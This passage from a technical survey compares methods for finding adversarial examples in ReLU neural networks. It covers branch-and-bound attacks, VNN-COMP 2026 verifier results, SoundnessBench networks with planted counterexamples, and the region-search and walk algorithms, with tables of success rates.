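Zhang and colleagues tested different combinations of components on models A and B. For model A, they counted successes among the 20 images that the full attack could break. For model B, they used all 616 hard instances.

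| Version | Model A, out of 20 | Model B, out of 616 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search from the root | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided beam search and neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
| All three | 20 | 32 |

Using the bounds doubled the number of successes on model A but added only two on model B. Guided beam search alone did worse than the plain MIP solver, which found adversarial examples for 20 images on each model. Neighbourhood search made the largest difference on model B, raising the number of successes from 6 to 31. With neighbourhood search in place, diving added only one more success, as we would expect if both fix the same neurons.

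Most of the gain on model B therefore depended on searching near the activation patterns of near misses. The experiments don't include neighbourhood search without beam search, so it is unclear whether neighbourhood search needs the near misses that beam search may add to the pool, or whether those from PGD would be enough. If PGD's near misses are enough, a much simpler attack would do almost as well. It would run PGD many times, fix the neurons on which the results agree, and give the remaining neurons to a MIP solver.

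### Verifiers as attacks in 2026

In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), tools have a limited time on each problem to prove a property of a network or produce a counterexample, which in robustness problems is an adversarial example. They gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that tools combining bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound did best, as in 2025.

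α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. The runner-up, Vibecheck, uses similar techniques, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. The entry for α,β-CROWN doesn't list BaB-Attack among its components.

One competitor, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with bound propagation, without branching. The report gives results for both SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN on 16 main-track benchmarks, and comparing the two tools' results gives an estimate of how many counterexamples need more than a gradient attack.

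| Benchmark | Counterexamples from SuperSimple | Counterexamples from α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 0 | 45 |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logic problems) | 34 | 50 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 38 | 47 |
| ML4ACOPF (power systems) | 0 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 35 | 38 |
| CORA (image classification) | 126 | 127 |
| Ten others combined | 774 | 774 |
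| Total | 1,007 | 1,087 |

SuperSimple found 80 fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN. Of that difference, 61 came from SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, two synthetic benchmarks built to test verifiers. On image classifiers from the CORA, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks and a benchmark of networks with certified training, α,β-CROWN found 209 counterexamples and SuperSimple found 205.

Not all 80 required branch and bound either. The SAT ReLU networks encode 3-SAT formulas, much like the network in the proof of worst-case hardness, and half of the formulas have a solution. SuperSimple's PGD solved 34 of the 50 satisfiable instances. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and optimises from sampled inputs, solved 49. The power-system networks also contain sigmoid and trigonometric functions, so the six misses there are weak evidence about ReLU networks.

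Image benchmarks favour PGD in one respect, because problems that no tool can solve don't count as misses. Such problems remain for the networks with certified training. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN ran on 60,000 robustness problems from six of these networks, with 1,000 seconds for each, and left 2,994 (5%) undecided. On the worst network, it left 14% undecided. The competition used 60 of these problems, chosen to include many difficult ones. α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and found 11 counterexamples, which left 22 problems open. Vibecheck and SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples each, so branch and bound settled many more problems than PGD but found no additional adversarial examples.

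### Networks with hidden adversarial examples

For an undecided image, nobody knows whether an adversarial example exists. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty by training networks to have adversarial examples in known places. The networks were meant mainly to catch verifiers that wrongly claim a proof, but they can also be used to test attacks.

They generated random inputs with random labels and chose a perturbation for each of ten inputs per network. Each perturbation moves every coordinate by at least 98% of the budget, so the perturbed input lies near a corner of the allowed box. They then trained the network to misclassify these chosen points and, in conflict with that goal, to correctly classify the perturbed inputs that PGD found. They kept the margin of misclassification small because a larger one would have made the points easier to find. Training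 on only the latest PGD results was unstable, because each fix could undo an earlier one, so they kept the perturbations from the last 300 rounds.

Of the 260 adversarial examples planted in 26 networks, 206 were missed by both AutoAttack and PGD with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts. Most of the networks are ordinary ReLU networks with 10 to 75 inputs, but some use sigmoid or tanh activations and some are transformers. Zhou and colleagues measured the planted points' distance from the decision boundary in two of the networks. In one, with a perturbation budget of 0.5, the average ℓ∞ distance was 0.00026, about a two-thousandth of the budget. Strong attacks can therefore miss adversarial examples even in small networks, although these networks were trained to make attacks miss them.

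Branch and bound found few of the hidden examples at first. The 2024 version of α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations with 100 seconds per problem, found none in ReLU networks with one or two convolutional layers and 2.5% in those with three. In fully connected networks, it found 5.5% with four hidden layers and 12.5% with five, as the paper counts layers. Splitting the input box instead of activations found 0% and 25%, respectively, in the same fully connected networks. Searching over patterns had no consistent advantage over a systematic search of the input, at least with so few inputs.

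The competition later adopted new problems of this kind. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem had a counterexample, so a tool could have guessed that one existed, but it still had to produce it. The 2026 version had 60 problems, and several tools proved the property for 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 and Vibecheck for 39, compared with 14 for n2v, 13 for NeuralSAT, 7 for PyRAT and none for SuperSimple.

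This is the largest measured advantage of a branch-and-bound tool over PGD, but its cause is uncertain. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and may have known better than others how to tune a tool for it. Given Vibecheck's 39 successes, though, inside knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Both tools combine several methods, including MIP solving, and Ladner and colleagues don't report which method found each counterexample. A better PGD implementation than SuperSimple's might also have found some of these counterexamples, since n2v is described as using PGD to find them.

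SoundnessBench also exposed a risk for any attack that discards parts of the search tree. In the 2024 tests, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported some properties as proved even though Zhou and colleagues knew a counterexample to each. Both tools used a library that computed bounds as if the windows of an average-pooling layer never overlapped or left gaps. When they did, the computed lower bound could be higher than the real minimum, and an attack that relied on it could discard the part of the tree containing the adversarial example. The library's developers have since fixed the error. It would not have affected Zhang and colleagues' results, because none of their six networks has a pooling layer.

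## Walking from one linear region to the next

Branch and bound fixes the states of a few neurons at a time and may need hundreds of rounds to reach a single linear region. An attack can instead get a complete activation pattern by running one forward pass on a real input, then search that input's region exactly. Starting from a real input also avoids patterns that no input produces. The attacker still has to choose which region to search next.

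### The closest adversarial example in a region

The attack that Croce and Hein published in 2018, called the region search below, looks for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the class. It picks a point y and computes the affine function w·x + c that equals the margin in y's region. It then solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to w·(x₀ + δ) + c ≤ 0 and x₀ + δ in the region of y,

together with the limits on pixel values. The attack solves this convex quadratic program for each rival class it considers and keeps the shortest perturbation. The region doesn't have to contain x₀, and if the decision boundary doesn't pass through it, the program usually has no solution.

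In the one-input network, suppose the attacker already knows that x = −1 is misclassified. The margin in the region containing that point is 0.7 + 0.8x, so the constraint is x ≤ −0.875, and the closest such point to x₀ = 0 is −0.875. Solving this single program gives the nearest adversarial boundary exactly. The same program for the region containing x₀ has no solution.

In a larger network, it is hard to choose which neighbouring region to move to when following the decision boundary, because the solution usually lies where many faces meet. The number of regions that meet there grows roughly exponentially with the number of faces. If 30 boundaries cross at the solution, there can be 2³⁰, or about a billion, regions around it, and all the others might be worse than the current one.

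Croce and Hein therefore choose regions at random. Their attack draws a point near a known adversarial example, finds its activation pattern, and solves the program for that region. Part of the search stays close to the best example found so far. The rest samples points near ten examples whose perturbations are at most 1.5 times as long as the best one's, in case the best one lies in a poor part of the boundary. With their settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image. Large regions are more likely to contain a random point, so the search covers more of the input space than it would if every region were equally likely to be chosen.

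### Comparisons with the Carlini–Wagner attack

On two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden neurons, the region search matched the exact minimum perturbation computed with a MIP solver for all 50 test images. The Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations were 3% and 7% longer than the minimum on average, and about 45% longer in the worst cases. The region search took about two seconds or less per image and the solver took more than 1,000 seconds, although Croce and Hein's own version of the solver may have been slower than necessary.

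Croce and Hein then compared the two attacks on 18 larger networks, which had one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. They trained each architecture on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. On 16 of the networks, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were on average 1.3% to 9.0% longer than the other attack's.

The two exceptions were the ten-layer MNIST networks. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations were shorter than Croce and Hein's by 1.1% on the network with ordinary training and by 0.3% on the one with adversarial training. The 0.3% average excludes the 12.2% of images for which the Carlini–Wagner attack found no adversarial example. Croce and Hein count the adversarially trained network as a success for their method, so they report an improvement in all experiments but one.

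The region search did much worse than its average on some images. On one, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation was only 27% as long as the one from the region search. To see whether more searching would help, Croce and Hein took 79 images on which the Carlini–Wagner attack had been clearly better, all from tests on one network, and ran the region search six more times, starting each run from the previous result. It overtook the Carlini–Wagner attack on 24 of them. On some images, the results improved by more than 30% as late as the seventh run, so the search had stopped well before it ran out of better regions.

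### Making the region search scale

The 2018 attack worked only on fully connected networks with up to about 10,000 neurons. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended it to convolutional and residual networks with up to 2.88 million neurons.

The main obstacle was the size of the matrix of inequalities that defines a region. For the largest network, the matrix would have 2.88 million rows of 3,072 numbers and take up about 35 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. The new solver does not store this matrix. It only needs to multiply the matrix or its transpose by a vector, which it can do with a forward or backward pass through the network. The calculation therefore fits on a GPU and runs about a thousand times faster than before.

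The solver works on the dual problem, whose value is always a lower bound on the length of the shortest perturbation in the region. Once this bound exceeds the length of the best perturbation found so far, the region can't contain a better one, and the solver moves on. It also stops after 500 iterations and returns an approximate answer. The attack then tests that answer on the real network and, if it isn't adversarial, tries points slightly further out.

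The starting point also changed. The first version started from DeepFool, a fast attack that repeatedly steps to where the local affine function predicts the decision boundary. In the one-input network without a budget, DeepFool would jump from 0 to 1.5, where the local function predicts a boundary at 0, so it would jump back. The 2019 version starts from the closest training image that the network correctly assigns to another class. A binary search along the line from that image to x₀ finds a point on the decision boundary. This uses no gradient, so a trap near x₀ doesn't affect the starting point.

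### How far other attacks had overestimated robustness

Croce and colleagues compared this attack with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool under ℓ2 budgets. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 test images for selected networks and budgets; lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Network | ℓ2 budget | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
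| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.0 | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 2.5 | 36.6% | 46.4% | 41.6% |
| MNIST, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| MNIST, trained for large regions (ℓ∞) | 2.0 | 27.0% | 41.2% | 4.8% |
| Traffic signs, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 1.25 | 13.0% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.2 | 42.2% | 43.2% | 43.4% |
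| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 1.25 | 30.2% | 11.4% | 12.4% |

On the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the best established attack failed on more than half of the images, while the region search failed on 3.2%. The network in the fourth row uses the training method that Croce and colleagues designed to enlarge linear regions. In the main experiments, which exclude networks trained for provable robustness, the region search was never more than 5 percentage points behind the best attack. Each of the other attacks was at least 50 points behind for at least one combination of network and budget.

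These figures come from the worst cases. Every gap of more than ten points between the region search and the best competitor occurred on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations and then attacked with ℓ2 ones. On traffic signs the largest gap was 4.2 points, and on CIFAR-10 the Carlini–Wagner attack was usually about as good. On the network with 2.88 million neurons, the region search was within one point of PGD with 1,000 starts at nine of ten budgets, and three points better (three images out of 100) at the tenth.

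The large gaps may come from the region search's different starting points rather than from solving whole regions. Other researchers had earlier run 11 attacks of various kinds on the same ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with a budget of 1.5. Together, these left 35% of images unbroken, much closer to the region search's 25.8% than to the 74.8% that PGD left with 10,000 starts. So at least one attack that didn't solve regions also avoided most of PGD's failures. Starting PGD from the same boundary points would help separate the two explanations. The comparison also predates AutoAttack.

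The region search took 150 hours on one GPU for 500 images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, or 18 minutes per image. The Carlini–Wagner attack took 55 hours. PGD took 18 hours for each budget, so the five budgets tested would take about 90 hours. The region search gives results for all budgets at once because it minimises the distance.

### Some regions are large

The researchers also looked at how far a single program moved the input. For the traffic-sign networks, they show pairs of images that look quite different but, according to the paper, lie in the same linear region. They chose which pairs to show. The second image may also lie slightly outside the region because the solver is approximate.

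This is compatible with the tiny distances to the nearest boundary that Hanin and Rolnick measured in ordinary networks, because a region with a face close by can still extend far in other directions. For example, a cube with 784 dimensions and sides of 0.1 has faces only 0.05 from its centre, but its opposite corners are 2.8 apart. A convex program can find the best point in the whole of such a region, even though a small gradient step can leave it.

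### MILP Walk and LP Walk

Researchers in mathematical optimisation developed similar searches to maximise functions that are slow or expensive to evaluate, such as the yield of an industrial process. They train a network to approximate the function and then look for the input that gives the network's highest output. An attacker can use the same methods to maximise −f within the budget.

*Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (Perakis and Tsiourvas, 2022) introduced the method now called MILP Walk. The method draws a random input, fixes its activation pattern, and solves a linear program for the best point in that region. It then frees the on/off variables of the neurons whose pre-activation is zero at that point, keeps the others fixed, and solves the resulting small MIP. This searches all the neighbouring regions that touch the point. MILP Walk repeats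 this step until the objective stops improving, then draws a new random input. Zhang and colleagues' neighbourhood search also solves a MIP with most neurons fixed, but it frees the neurons whose on/off states differ between near misses.

LP Walk, which Tong and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the MIP. After solving the linear program for one region, it continues in the same direction by 1% of the distance it has just moved. This usually takes it into the next region, where it solves another linear program. It stops when the next region has no better point. (The printed loop makes its final comparison after the extra step, and so would stop whenever that step led to an improvement, which can't be what the authors intended.)

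Both walks fail from x = 0 in the one-input network. The linear program for the middle region gives x = 0.5, where the margin is 0.2. MILP Walk then frees neuron b and searches the middle and right regions together, but their lowest margin is also at 0.5. LP Walk steps to 0.505, in the right region, but the linear program there gives x = 0.5 again. Both walks end at the same local minimum as PGD, though they reach it in fewer steps and locate it more precisely.

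The full LP Walk method would still succeed, because it starts from the solution to the linear relaxation of the whole network rather than from the original image. In this example, that solution is the adversarial input at −1. To find more starting points, the method forces neurons into the opposite state one after another, giving priority to those whose relaxed on/off variable differs most from their real state, and solves the relaxation again each time.

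### The gradient walk and its ratio test

In December 2025, Tong and colleagues replaced the linear program with a gradient step followed by a projection, which takes much less computation. Their gradient walk combines these steps with random restarts near the best point found.

One version also adapts the step size to the linear regions, using a ratio test to estimate the distance to the next boundary. It moves the input by one full gradient and records the change Δgᵢ in every pre-activation gᵢ. If a pre-activation changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero after −gᵢ/Δgᵢ gradient lengths. Negative ratios correspond to boundaries behind the input, so the method ignores them and takes the smallest remaining ratio, u. The estimated distance is u times the gradient's length.

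At x = 0 in the one-input network, the gradient of −f is 0.2.

| Neuron | Pre-activation at 0 | Pre-activation at 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1.2 | −5 |
| b | −0.5 | −0.3 | 2.5 |
| c | −0.4 | −0.6 | −2 |

The smallest non-negative ratio is 2.5, so the next boundary is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 away, which is correct. The test is always exact for the first hidden layer. In deeper layers, it can be wrong if the trial move crosses a boundary, because the later pre-activations don't change at a constant rate across it.

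The step-size rule is meant for deep networks, whose gradients can become so small that ordinary steps barely move the input. With the settings in the paper, it reduces to a simple formula:

step length = max(γ‖∇f‖, u),

where γ is the learning rate. The next boundary is u‖∇f‖ away, so a step of length u covers 1/‖∇f‖ times that distance. With a gradient of length 0.01, the step would be 100 times as long as the distance to the boundary, and would probably cross many regions.

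Long steps don't guarantee an escape. From x = 0, the rule gives a step of 2.5, which the projection cuts off at x = 1. The next step has length 1.25 and ends at x = −0.25, just short of the ridge at −0.4, and the step after that returns to x = 1. With any learning rate up to 3, the input alternates between these two points, where the margins are 0.4 and 0.35, both higher than at the start.

### Which walk wins at which size

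In nearly all the tests of these three methods, the task was to find the highest output of a network with random, untrained weights, not to attack a classifier.

| Methods compared | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP Walk and exact MIP solvers | 1–2 | 100 | 5–1,000 | MILP Walk better with two layers and at least 20 inputs, equal or slightly better with one layer |
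| LP Walk and MILP Walk | 1–3 | 100 or 500 | 10–1,000 | LP Walk better with 500 neurons and at least 100 inputs, similar with 10 inputs |
| Gradient walk and LP Walk | 2–8 | 100–10,000 | 10–1,000 | LP Walk better on the shallowest and narrowest networks, gradient walk better as they grow |
| Gradient walk with and without the ratio test | 2–8 | 100–10,000 | 10–1,000 | Ratio test helps with six or eight layers and at least 100 inputs, hurts with two layers |

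The time each move takes explains most of this. On networks with two layers of 500 neurons and 100 inputs, LP Walk completed about 25 searches in an hour, and MILP Walk completed one. A MILP Walk move is at least as good as an LP Walk move from the same point, but it takes too long on large networks. LP Walk likewise gained on the gradient walk when both had more time. The gradient walk's two-hour runs also exclude the time needed to tune it. Trying 45 combinations of settings on five networks, for five minutes each, takes almost 19 hours for every network size.

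The 2024 paper includes one attack, on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. The absolute changes to all pixels could add up to at most 5 (the ℓ1 norm). For 5 of the 50 images, LP Walk found an adversarial example within an hour and the MIP solver Gurobi did not. The paper doesn't compare LP Walk with the gradient attack PGD, so this result doesn't show that walking through regions finds adversarial examples a gradient attack would miss.

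### Starting points and random jumps

In the one-input network, the starting point matters more than the way a method moves.

| Search, without restarts | Start | Where it ends | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step size 0.2 | 0 | Alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.22 and 0.24 |
| MILP Walk or LP Walk | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gradient walk with ratio test | 0 | Alternates between 1 and −0.25 | 0.4 and 0.35 |
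| LP Walk from the relaxed solution | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Region search | −1 | −0.875 | 0 |

MILP Walk has the same 30% chance of success as PGD when its starting point is chosen at random. In the version with 20 inputs, either method would need about 29 billion random starts on average.

Random jumps from the best point found so far do much better. In that network, a jump has to move a stuck coordinate from 0.5 past −0.4 without moving the successful coordinates out of the left region. Tong and colleagues tried noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 20, divided by the square root of the number of inputs. If we treat the result as a standard deviation, a scale of 2 frees each stuck coordinate with probability 2.2% and keeps each successful one with probability 91%. From a typical first run with 14 stuck coordinates, the search would need at most about 700 jumps on average to free them all. With a scale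 of 0.2, practically no jump would free even one. With a scale of 20, each jump would disturb so many successful coordinates that freeing just the last stuck one would take about 180,000 jumps. The example favours this strategy because its coordinates don't interact, whereas those of a real classifier do.

An attacker would also have to change the gradient walk's restart rule. As printed, a step counts towards a restart only if it improves the objective by less than a small fraction of its value. For an attacker maximising −f, that value is negative until the attack succeeds, so no improvement is small enough to count and the search never restarts. Counting steps that make no progress would avoid this.

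The 2019 region search chooses the length of each jump at random. If its best perturbation has length ‖δ‖, the next jump has length ‖δ‖X⁶ or ‖δ‖X⁹, where X is a random number between 0 and 1. With the exponent 6, half of the jumps are shorter than ‖δ‖/64, but 11% are longer than ‖δ‖/2. On an ordinary MNIST network, Croce and colleagues found that exponents from 3 to 9 gave similar results. An exponent of 1, which makes long jumps much more common, was clearly worse.

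No jump is longer than ‖δ‖, so none can land beyond the original image on the opposite side. The attack can find a closer adversarial example there only if a sampled region happens to extend that far or a series of jumps leads around the image. Starting in several rival classes therefore helps, and the researchers used between 3 and 15 starting points per image.
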